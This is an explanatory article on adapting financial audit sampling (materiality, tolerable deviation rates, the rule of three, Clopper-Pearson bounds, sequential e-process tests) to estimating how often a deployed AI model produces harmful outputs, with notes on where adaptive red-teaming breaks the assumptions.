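# Audit sampling as a model for estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs, and where red-teaming breaks it

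## How financial auditors reach an opinion from a sample

In audit sampling, an auditor examines some of the items in a set of records to draw a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors rely on it because a large company records far more transactions in a year than anyone could check. Over several decades, regulators and professional bodies have written detailed rules on how to choose the items, how many failures to accept and how confident a conclusion the sample can support.

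Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. A deployed model, one already in use, may produce millions of outputs a day, and some of them will be harmful. Nobody can read them all, yet users, regulators and the company itself want to know how often harmful outputs occur. The auditors' method could be used to estimate this if its assumptions also hold for AI models. Those assumptions are easiest to see in accounting.

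### What an audit claims

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which report what the company owns, owes and has earned. Investors and lenders have reason to be wary of figures that managers compile about their own performance, so an independent auditor examines the statements and publishes an opinion. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* states that the purpose of an audit is to raise users' confidence in the statements. The opinion addresses whether the managers prepared the statements, "in all material respects", according to an accepted set of accounting rules. It gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

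Before giving an opinion, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, which IFAC defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor collects evidence until audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially wrong statements, falls to an acceptably low level. The international standards set no percentage for that level. National regulators adopt these standards with small additions. *ISA (Ireland) 200* (2023), the version from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, describes the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

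IAASA gives several reasons why the assurance can never be complete. Some estimates in financial statements have a range of acceptable answers, so further checking cannot remove the uncertainty. Managers may withhold information, deliberately or not. People who commit fraud may forge documents and collude, and the auditor has no legal power of search. Users also want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, although IAASA says that expense alone does not justify skipping a procedure that has no substitute. IAASA accepts that even a properly conducted audit will sometimes miss a material misstatement.

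*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees audits of public companies, lets an auditor accept some uncertainty when the cost and time of examining all the data justify it, given the damage that a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. Otherwise the auditor has to examine everything, which the standard says is seldom the case. That judgement is about account balances, and it need not hold for every kind of harmful output, because missing a set of instructions for a biological weapon could do far more damage than missing an invoice.

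IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, also allows accountants to give limited assurance, which is weaker than reasonable assurance. The practitioner accepts a greater risk of being wrong, but the work must still increase users' confidence by more than an inconsequential amount. According to *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the practitioner keeps the same level of materiality but runs fewer tests or draws smaller samples. The conclusion is worded negatively, saying that nothing "came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement, whereas a reasonable assurance conclusion is a positive opinion that the statement is fair.

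Readers learn little from the negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion unless they also know how thoroughly the practitioner looked for problems. ICAEW advises practitioners to describe their work in plain English because the level of comfort that limited assurance provides varies widely. It also warns that non-financial information, such as a carbon footprint that one person has calculated on a spreadsheet, often lacks the cross-checks of double-entry bookkeeping.

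### How large an error matters

Auditors look for material errors, not every error. An error is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the financial statements. Under *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), a standard from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, auditors commonly start by using their judgement to choose a percentage of a headline figure. For a manufacturer, this might be 5 percent of pre-tax profit, so a firm with a pre-tax profit of £10 million would have a materiality of £500,000.

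Small errors can together reach £500,000, and some may go undetected, so the auditor works to a lower figure, called performance materiality. The tolerable misstatement applies this concept to a particular sample. It is the amount of money by which the records being sampled may be wrong before the auditor stops accepting them, and it may be equal to or lower than performance materiality.

The FRC notes that a misstatement below the materiality threshold may still be material because of its circumstances, but that auditors cannot practicably design procedures to detect every misstatement that is material solely because of its nature. This seriously limits how well the method transfers to AI models, because sampling is good at finding common errors but poor at finding a single item that matters because of its nature. The FRC also has auditors consider the needs of users of financial statements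 as a group, not the effect on particular individuals, whereas a chatbot's harmful output may harm only one person.

### Counting failures and adding up money

FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022) distinguishes tests of controls from tests of details. A test of controls checks whether the company's own safeguards work, for instance whether a manager approved each payment. Its result is usually the rate of failures among the items tested. A test of details looks for misstatements in the figures themselves, and its result is a sum of money.

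In a PCAOB example of a test of details, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, for a sample of 50, and finds overstatements totaling $3,000. Dividing by the fraction sampled, one twentieth, gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. The auditor compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, allowing for the chance that the sample understates the misstatement in the population. In another PCAOB example, the tolerable misstatement is $50,000 and the projection is $10,000, which leaves plenty of room for that chance, whereas a projection close to $50,000 would leave too little.

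Auditors cannot infer one result directly from the other. A payment that lacks an approval may still be genuine and correctly recorded, so the PCAOB expects misstatements to occur at a lower rate than control failures. Under the FRC's rules, finding no misstatements is not evidence that the controls work either.

Auditors combine the two kinds of test. According to GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes jointly with the federal inspectors general, an auditor who finds the controls effective can do less testing of the figures. PCAOB expresses the relationship as a product:

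AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk that the auditor will accept. IR, inherent risk, is how prone the records are to material error without controls. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such an error, AP is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and TD is the risk that the sample of details misses it. If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent, sets IR at its maximum of 1, and puts CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent, then TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.50 × 0.30), or about 33 percent. The auditor can accept such a high risk of the sample missing a material error because there is other evidence to rely on. Without that evidence, CR and AP both rise to 1, and TD falls to 5 percent.

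The PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid, not a complete calculation, and its inputs are subjective. It still explains why audit samples can be surprisingly small. Auditors combine the sample with other evidence, so using the same sample size without that evidence copies only part of the method.

### What the sample stands for

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines the population as the whole set of data that the auditor samples and wants to draw a conclusion about. It defines sampling units as the individual items in the population, such as invoices, bank credits or single units of currency. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) contains the same definitions.

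This definition combines two things that statisticians separate, the population and the sampling frame. The frame is the list or stream from which the items are actually drawn, and it may leave out part of the population. ISA 530 has no term for the frame, but under it the auditor gathers evidence that the population is complete. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who samples the debts in a company's books will never find a debt that nobody recorded, however large the sample. To find one, the auditor has to sample another source, such as the payments the company made in the following weeks, which may include payment for the unrecorded purchase.

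Sampling risk is the chance that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would by applying the same procedure to every item. The auditor may miss a problem or see one that isn't there. Auditors worry mainly about missing a problem, because a false alarm usually leads to more work, which corrects the mistake. Larger samples reduce sampling risk.

Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling. The auditor may choose an unsuitable procedure, or examine a faulty document and miss the fault. Checking the entire population would not reduce this risk. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make it negligible, which is plausible when the auditor is checking whether a form is signed, but much less plausible when careful people disagree about whether an item is a failure.

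### A control test, step by step

Suppose a company made 40,000 payments last year, and a manager had to approve each one in advance. The auditor wants to know whether staff followed this rule. The thresholds and sample size below come from the PCAOB's illustration.

The auditor begins by defining a deviation, meaning a failure to apply the control as the company prescribed it. A payment with no approval on file is clearly a deviation. It is less clear whether a payment counts if it was approved a day late, or by a manager whose authority had lapsed. IAASA wants the definition to be clear enough for the auditor to count all the relevant failures and nothing else. If the auditor settled the doubtful cases only after seeing the results, the count would depend partly on the answer the auditor hoped for.

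The auditor next sets the tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest failure rate in the population that the auditor will accept while still relying on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and wants most of the assurance to come from the sample. A rate of 10 percent or more may be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely on the control less or can draw on other tests. Here the auditor chooses 5 percent.

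The auditor then draws 60 payments at random from the whole year's list. Every payment must have a chance of selection, including those from the quiet weeks in August and those from the small branch office. IAASA describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations, so 60 items would serve about as well for 400,000 payments as for 40,000. This makes the method attractive for assessing millions of model outputs.

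The auditor then applies the same procedure to each of the 60 items. If one is a properly cancelled cheque, the auditor replaces it with another item. If the paperwork for a payment is missing and no suitable alternative procedure is possible, IAASA requires the auditor to count the payment as a deviation, so a company cannot improve its result by losing documents.

If all 60 sampled payments were properly approved, the auditor's best estimate of the rate of unapproved payments in the population is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If 5 percent of all payments lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would still contain no unapproved payments about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95 to the 60th power). The PCAOB regards that as an acceptably low sampling risk, so the auditor may conclude that the true rate is at most 5 percent.

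With two deviations the auditor may reach the opposite conclusion, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 percent. That is below the tolerable rate, but by a small enough margin that it could be due to chance. PCAOB's illustration doesn't cover a single deviation, but if the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain one deviation or none about 19 percent of the time. That is well above the 5 to 10 percent risk that PCAOB mentions as a level an auditor might allow.

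Auditors can use a table to allow for sampling risk. McGraw Hill's *Exhibit EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces one from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Two deviations in a sample of 200 give a sample rate of 1 percent, but the upper limit in the table is 3.2 percent. The auditor compares this limit with the tolerable rate.

As well as counting deviations, the auditor has to find out why they occurred. If they share a feature, such as the same branch or month, the auditor may examine every payment with that feature. Deviations may also be deliberate, which raises the possibility of fraud. To treat a deviation as a one-off, the auditor needs a high degree of certainty and additional evidence, and IAASA expects such cases to be extremely rare. If the control has failed the test, the FRC tells the auditor to decide whether to test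 it further or rely on direct tests of the figures instead.

### Random selection and selection by judgement

Under IAASA's definition, a sample is statistical only if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the result, including the sampling risk. Random selection gives each item a known probability of being chosen. A sample that lacks either feature is non-statistical, however large it is.

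Haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system or conscious bias, does not qualify as random. A block of consecutive items rarely supports a conclusion about the full set of records, because neighbouring entries tend to resemble each other. Taking every fiftieth item can work, provided the records contain no pattern that repeats at the same interval.

The standards nonetheless permit selection by judgement. PCAOB accepts that either statistical or judgemental sampling can provide enough evidence when the auditor applies it properly, and lets the auditor weigh the extra cost of training and design for statistical sampling against its benefits. It expects a judgemental sample to be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger. The 4.6 percent figure in the payments example, however, depends entirely on random selection. An auditor who picks 60 payments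 by eye and finds nothing wrong has some evidence about the control, but cannot calculate how often such a sample would look clean if the control were failing.

An auditor can select items at random without giving every item the same chance of selection. The auditor can divide the population into strata, groups of similar items, and sample some strata more heavily than others, but can project each stratum's results only to that stratum. When testing monetary amounts, the auditor can also give larger balances a greater chance of selection, because the ledger lists the size of each balance beforehand. A conversation log has no equivalent record of how much harm each conversation contains.

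### The same terms for a deployed model

Applying audit vocabulary to AI models requires some choices that accounting has already made, such as which unit to count. If a hundred conversations of ten replies each contain one harmful reply, the harm rate is 1 percent per conversation but 0.1 percent per output. Either measure is fair, but a reader who does not know which one the tester used could be wrong by a factor of ten.

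Another choice is which kind of audit test to follow. Measuring a harm rate resembles a test of controls because both count failures. But a missing signature is only a sign that money may have gone astray, while a harmful output that reaches a user may itself be the damage, like a misstatement found in a test of details. Auditors can add large and small misstatements together because both are measured in money. Harmful outputs have no common unit, so a simple count gives a rude reply the same weight as a dangerous instruction.

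Another difference is that financial auditors examine the past. IFAC defines historical financial information as information about past events, or about conditions at points in the past. When the auditor draws a year-end sample, the ledger for that year is closed, and the auditor's choice of items cannot change the payments in it. Auditors carry out some tests before the year ends, but FRC then requires further evidence for the remaining months. An AI model's outputs from last month are also a closed population, but next month's are not, because the company may alter the model and users will send it new requests. Some of those users will be trying to make it misbehave, and they may have learned from earlier attempts.

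| Auditing term | In the payments example | For a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling unit | One payment | One output, or one conversation |
| Deviation | A payment without the required approval | An output that breaks a stated definition of harmful, or a conversation that contains one |
| Population | All payments in the financial year | All outputs in a stated use and period |
| Sampling frame | The list of recorded payments | The logs from which the tester draws, which may leave out some users or products |
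| Rate of deviation | Share of payments without approval | Harm rate |
| Tolerable rate of deviation | 5 percent, fixed before sampling | The highest harm rate that the tester will accept, fixed before sampling |
| Upper limit | The highest deviation rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence | The upper bound on the harm rate |
| Materiality | An error that could influence users' economic decisions | The size or kind of harm that would change the decisions of people relying on the report |
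| Tolerable misstatement | A maximum error in money, used in tests of details | No direct equivalent, unless the tester assigns weights to different harms |
| Sampling risk | The 60 payments happen to look better or worse than the full 40,000 | The sampled outputs happen to look better or worse than the full period |
| Non-sampling risk | The auditor overlooks a missing approval | The grader, the person or model that labels outputs, mistakes a harmful output for a harmless one |
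| Reasonable assurance | A positive opinion, with high but not absolute confidence | A positive conclusion that the harm rate in the period did not exceed the tolerable rate |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to the practitioner's attention, after less work | The same negative wording, applied to a statement about the harm rate |

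## How many outputs must be checked to support a claim about a harm rate

The auditor in the payments example needed only 60 clean items because a failure rate of 5 percent was tolerable. Few companies could accept a chatbot that produced harmful outputs that often, so anyone testing an AI model will usually want to support a claim of a much lower rate. A rate ten times lower requires a sample about ten times larger.

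The simplest calculation assumes that the tester draws outputs at random, that one harmful output doesn't make another more likely, and that the grader labels every output correctly. Unlike the audit risk model, it also assumes that the sample is the only evidence.

### When the sample contains no harmful outputs

Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs is harmful. A randomly drawn output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester sets p to the tolerable rate and chooses n so that a clean sample would be unlikely from a model that bad. For 95 percent confidence, the probability of a clean sample must be at most 5 percent:

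(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

With a tolerable rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.07, so the tester needs 299 outputs.

| Tolerable harm rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 percent | 230 | 299 | 459 |
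| 0.1 percent | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2.3 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent adds about half to the sample, while lowering the claimed maximum harm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies it by ten. If a person takes two minutes to grade an output, 299 outputs take about ten hours and 3 million take about 50 years of full-time work. For harms rare enough to require samples that large, researchers use methods such as importance sampling, which makes rare outputs more common in the test and then adjusts the estimate to correct for this.

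Auditors already use samples of this kind. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), an appendix to an audit guide from the US housing department's inspector general, sets a minimum of 65 items when the requirement is important, the tolerable rate is 5 percent and the auditor expects no exceptions. HUD OIG rounded that up from 64, slightly more than the 59 from the formula. In AI testing, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1 percent. AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts, is large enough for that rate but far too small for 1 in 10,000.

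For 95 percent confidence and small p, the required sample size is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Equivalently, if a sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Doctors know the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought it to surgeons' attention and recommends it for samples above 30, although even at 20 it gives an upper limit of 15 percent, close to the exact 14 percent. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk ranged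 from 0.4 percent to 12 percent across the series. Some of the surgeons had called their technique the method of choice, which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible on the basis of a single study.

An upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. If one company checks 299 outputs and another checks 2,995, and neither finds a harmful one, their upper bounds are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, even though their models may be equally safe. The same problem arises in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug has gone on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is because the trials were small.

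The rule also works for subgroups, using the number of outputs in the subgroup. If a tester checks 3,000 outputs and finds nothing harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.1 percent. If only 150 of those outputs are in Swahili, the upper bound for Swahili is 2 percent.

### When the sample contains some

Large samples often contain a failure or two. One harmful output raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. The auditors' table that McGraw Hill reproduces follows this pattern. For 300 items, its upper limit is 1.0 percent with no failures, 1.6 percent with one and 2.1 percent with two. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1 percent, a tester needs 299 outputs if none are harmful, 473 if one is and 628 if two are.

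Using the smaller sample can make an acceptable model more likely to fail the test. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the tolerable rate of 1 percent, has about a 26 percent chance of failing a test that checks 299 outputs and allows no harmful ones. If the tester checks 628 outputs and allows two harmful ones, the same model passes about 97 percent of the time. IAASA likewise has auditors use larger samples when they expect more deviations.

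The exact upper bound for any number of failures comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of harmful outputs in a random sample. If the tester finds x harmful outputs among n, the upper bound U is the solution to:

Σ C(n, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(n − k) = 1 − confidence, summed over k = 0, 1, ..., x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. At 95 percent confidence, U is the harm rate at which only 5 percent of samples would contain x or fewer harmful outputs. When x is zero, only the first term remains, and U is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is called the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is exact in the sense that its actual confidence level never falls below the stated one, even in small samples. This guarantee often makes the bound a little higher than it needs to be.

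*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version to harmful outputs. This version gives both a lower and an upper limit, so it splits the 5 percent chance of error between them. When a sample of n outputs contains no failures, the upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. For 299 outputs with no failures, the one-sided upper limit is 1.0 percent and the two-sided one is 1.2 percent, and a company could report either as "95 percent confidence".

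In their example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt and calculated 99 percent intervals for the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are), they found no harmful answers, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1.0, they found four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. To bound the harm rate of a deployed model, the tester has to sample from the prompts that users send as well as from the model's answers.

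### What 95 percent confidence means

A clean sample of 299 gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the harm rate, with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If testers calculated upper bounds this way for many models, at most 5 percent of the bounds would be lower than the true harm rate. Testers cannot tell from the calculation whether the model at hand is one of those cases. The result does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that this model's harm rate is below 1 percent, because the calculation starts from an assumed harm rate and gives the probability of the sample.

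A tester needs Bayesian statistics to give a probability for the harm rate itself. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible harm rate was before the test, and updates it with the sample. Most readers want this kind of result, but it depends on the prior, and a sample with no failures does little to correct a bad prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior can change the upper bound on a rate. In its example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging, without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the reaction rate. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, gives almost the same bound. Other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral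 can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what doctors already know. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, so they centre the prior on that rate and put a 95 percent chance on the new agent's rate being below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. They calculate that this prior carries only as much information as 28 patients. For an AI model, the obvious source for a prior is the record of earlier versions. The company usually holds that record and has an interest in a low figure, so a reader should also want to see the bound without the prior.

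They also warn that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent. Using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice, it was 5.3 percent, so the cautious bound had made her risk look smaller. Similarly, if a company used the upper bound on its old model's harm rate as the baseline for a new one, the new model would look like an improvement even if the two were equally harmful.

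Kaur avoids choosing a full prior by asking how much a clean result should shift the odds between two specific harm rates. If someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, 520 clean prompts should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth of their original value. These figures are useful to a company that says it has halved its harm rate, a claim that is harder to support than one that the rate is below a ceiling.

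### Why the number of outputs in use hardly matters

The sample size formula does not include the size of the population. If 1 percent of outputs are harmful, each randomly drawn output has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, whether the log contains a hundred thousand outputs or a billion.

The size of the population matters only when the sample is a large share of it, because each harmless output drawn then makes the next noticeably more likely to be harmful. To support a rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs a sample of 258 outputs, all harmless, from a population of 1,000, 294 from 10,000 and 299 from a million.

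Auditors still need to check a large fraction of a very small population. HUD OIG suggests at least 10 items for a population of 50 to 99, a much weaker test than its minimum of 65 for larger populations. If 5 of 99 items were faulty, a random sample of 10 would miss all of them about 58 percent of the time.

The size of the population does affect which rate is tolerable. A harm rate of 1 percent means 10 harmful outputs a day for a product that produces 1,000, and 100,000 a day for one that produces 10 million. To limit harmful outputs to about 10 a day, the larger company has to support a claim of one in a million. It would have to check about 26 percent of the day's outputs, or 2.6 million, to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those 10. A fixed sample size that works for claims about rates is therefore of little use for claims about small absolute numbers.

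### Several outputs from one conversation

Replies in one conversation tend to resemble each other. A user who has persuaded a chatbot to give one harmful reply may well get another in the next turn. Ten replies from one conversation therefore contain less information about the overall harm rate than ten replies from different conversations.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

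design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs the tester takes from each conversation, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outputs in the same conversation. If ρ is 0, the outputs can be treated as independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, the outputs in a conversation are either all harmful or all harmless, so checking ten of them gives no more information than checking one.

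With 10 turns per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The tester then needs 2.8 times as many outputs, about 840 instead of 299. A correlation of 0.2 describes strong clustering when harm is rare. If 1 percent of all outputs are harmful, then when one reply in a conversation is harmful, any other reply in it has about a 21 percent chance of being harmful too.

The formula comes from the variance of an estimated rate, so it is only an approximation for a test that allows no failures. The tester must also estimate ρ, and a pilot sample with two or three harmful outputs gives very little information about how they cluster. It is usually simpler to avoid the problem by drawing individual outputs at random from the whole log. In a log of millions of conversations, 299 random outputs will almost all come from different conversations. Alternatively, the tester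 can treat each conversation as the sampling unit and report the harm rate per conversation.

Outputs from separate conversations can also be dependent. One user may hold hundreds of conversations, and a business customer may send thousands of requests written from the same template. Test suites have a similar weakness if they contain many rewordings of the same request, because a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others.

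### Stopping when the result looks good

The sample sizes so far are correct only if the tester decides in advance how many outputs to check. Suppose a tester who wants to support a rate of 1 percent checks 299 outputs and finds a harmful one. Since 473 outputs are enough with one failure, the tester continues to 473, and then to 628 if a second failure turns up. A model with a true harm rate of 1 percent now has three chances to pass, and its cumulative probability of passing rises from 5.0 percent at the first stage to 7.6 percent by the second and 9.3 percent by the third.

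Drawing a fresh sample after each failed test is worse. If a company draws up to five samples of 299 this way and publishes only the clean one, the same model has about a 22 percent chance of passing. With no limit on the number of samples, a false pass is eventually certain. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who continuously checks an ordinary significance test, and stops as soon as it gives the desired result, will eventually get that result even when it is false.

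Sequential methods fix this by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the harm rate is 1 percent or more. The odds are set so that the bets are fair if the rate is exactly 1 percent and unfavourable if it is higher. If the claim is true, the tester cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check the total after every output and pass the model as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of passing a model whose harm rate is 1 percent or more. Statisticians call the running total an e-process, and they call a guarantee anytime-valid if it holds whenever the tester stops.

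The size of each bet depends on the harm rate the tester expects. A tester who suspects a rate of about 0.1 percent can multiply the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, for every harmless output, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, for every harmful one. The total reaches $20 after 332 outputs if none is harmful. Each harmful output loses nine tenths of the money, and it takes about 250 harmless outputs to win that back.

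| Harmful outputs found | Sample size fixed in advance | Outputs needed when the tester may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The sample sizes in both columns support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The first column requires the tester to choose a row before starting. The second lets the tester choose as results come in, but requires a larger sample. The ordinary zero-failure test is equivalent to betting all the money on each output being harmless, as a tester might if certain that the model never produces harmful outputs. Each harmless output multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so $1 grows to $20 after 299 outputs, but a single harmful output loses it all.

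The same idea produces confidence sequences, which are upper and lower limits that remain valid however often the tester looks at them. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) contains a version for systems that score every item automatically and have auditors check only some of them. The auditors may choose items as they go, provided they know the probability with which they selected each one. A company with several products could also run a separate test on each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes earlier work on merging such tests into one that is still valid at any stopping time.

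### Choosing what to test as the results come in

A tester who may stop at any time must still draw each output at random from the population, because the bets in the example above are fair only if the draws are random. According to Zhou and colleagues, testers of AI systems often build suites of 10 to 50 cases and use each result to decide where to look next. A tester who searches for harmful outputs will find more of them than an average user would, so such a sample cannot support a claim about the average harm rate.

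Zhou and colleagues therefore ask instead whether the system has a failure mode. They define this as a subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a target. They test two opposing claims. The first, which they call the model's null, is that no failure mode exists. The second, the auditor's null, is that the auditor's search method will settle on one within a stated number of observations.

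In each round the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a random case from it, scores the system's response and updates a bet against the null hypothesis that the system has no failure mode. Suppose the target is 85 percent accuracy and the auditor bets that the true figure in the subgroup is 60 percent. Every wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers in a row take a $1 stake past $20, which is enough to conclude that the system has a failure mode. The auditor can switch subgroups at any point, because if no failure mode exists, no subgroup offers a favourable bet.

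The auditor can make the test more sensitive by adjusting the assumed accuracy as results come in. Spreading the money over many possible starting points also makes it more sensitive, because losses made while the auditor is still learning where the system is weak then do not ruin the later bets.

The bet against the auditor's null starts only when the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find something. If this second bet succeeds, the system has passed the audit, but the result applies only to that auditor's search. It applies to the system as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

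The researchers first tested the method on 448 difficult science questions, using simulated right and wrong answers. They made the simulated system weak in chemistry to varying degrees, set a target of 85 percent and ran each setting 100 times with at most 250 observations. Adaptive auditors detected the weakness much more often than auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance, and the adaptive version with both refinements did best. An auditor who already knew where the weakness lay could finish in 15 to 25 observations. No method reported a failure mode when there was none, but the auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had one. Zhou and colleagues call this result mathematically correct but easy to misread as proof of robustness.

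Their second experiment used a real language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. With the target at 83 percent, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. The version with both refinements again did better than every other auditor except one that was given the weak categories from the start.

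These small samples are possible because the failures are common. In the experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5 percent of inputs, and in the science test its error rate had to exceed 15 percent. A system with such a failure mode therefore gets more than 0.75 percent of all inputs wrong (0.05 × 0.15). A model that produces a harmful output once in 10,000 requests could not have a failure mode under that definition, so it would be correct for it to pass. To detect harms that rare, the auditor would need a much smaller subgroup or a much lower error threshold, either of which would again increase the number of observations required.

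The guarantee also depends on where the test cases come from. An auditor with access to real inputs can draw at random from a subgroup of them, but one without access, perhaps because the product has not launched, has to write the cases or have a model generate them. Zhou and colleagues say the conclusion then applies to the inputs the generator tends to produce, and a failure mode found this way may be rarer among real users than the definition requires.

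## Thresholds, prior evidence and hand-picked samples: where auditors use judgement

To calculate a sample size, auditors must choose a tolerable rate and a confidence level. The formulas also assume random selection, but auditors often pick the items themselves. Researchers and regulators have studied how audit firms make these choices and found mistakes that AI testers could easily repeat.

### The 5 percent rule of thumb

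FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) covers audits of large London-listed companies, and in most of them the auditor set materiality as a percentage of some measure of profit. Common starting points included 5 percent of pre-tax profit and 1 percent of total assets. Auditors then plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality. FRC's *Snapshot 2 Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits* found that they most often set this at 75 percent of overall materiality.

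Practice varies more than these round numbers suggest. Dwyer (2022), in *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports*, found that auditors used many different benchmarks and a wide range of percentages. Yet auditors can come to treat the usual ranges as rules. FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026) summarises a discussion among practitioners, many of whom thought that the ranges in the 2017 review had become a standard. Auditors of small companies may lack the confidence to depart from it, even when the people who use the accounts would tolerate larger errors. Some feared that inspectors would automatically criticise an unusual figure. If a regulator published typical harm-rate thresholds only to describe current practice, AI companies might likewise treat them as rules.

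The participants also suggested that an auditor could ask the users of a small company's accounts how much error they would tolerate. That works when the users are a parent company or a bank. A chatbot has too many users to ask, and the people it harms may not be users.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) objects to mechanical thresholds for deciding whether an error is material. In its example, a company's managers and auditor decide that errors overstating net income by 4 percent are immaterial because they are below 5 percent. The bulletin accepts 5 percent as a first step, but states that exclusive reliance on any such threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". It instead treats an error as material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances.

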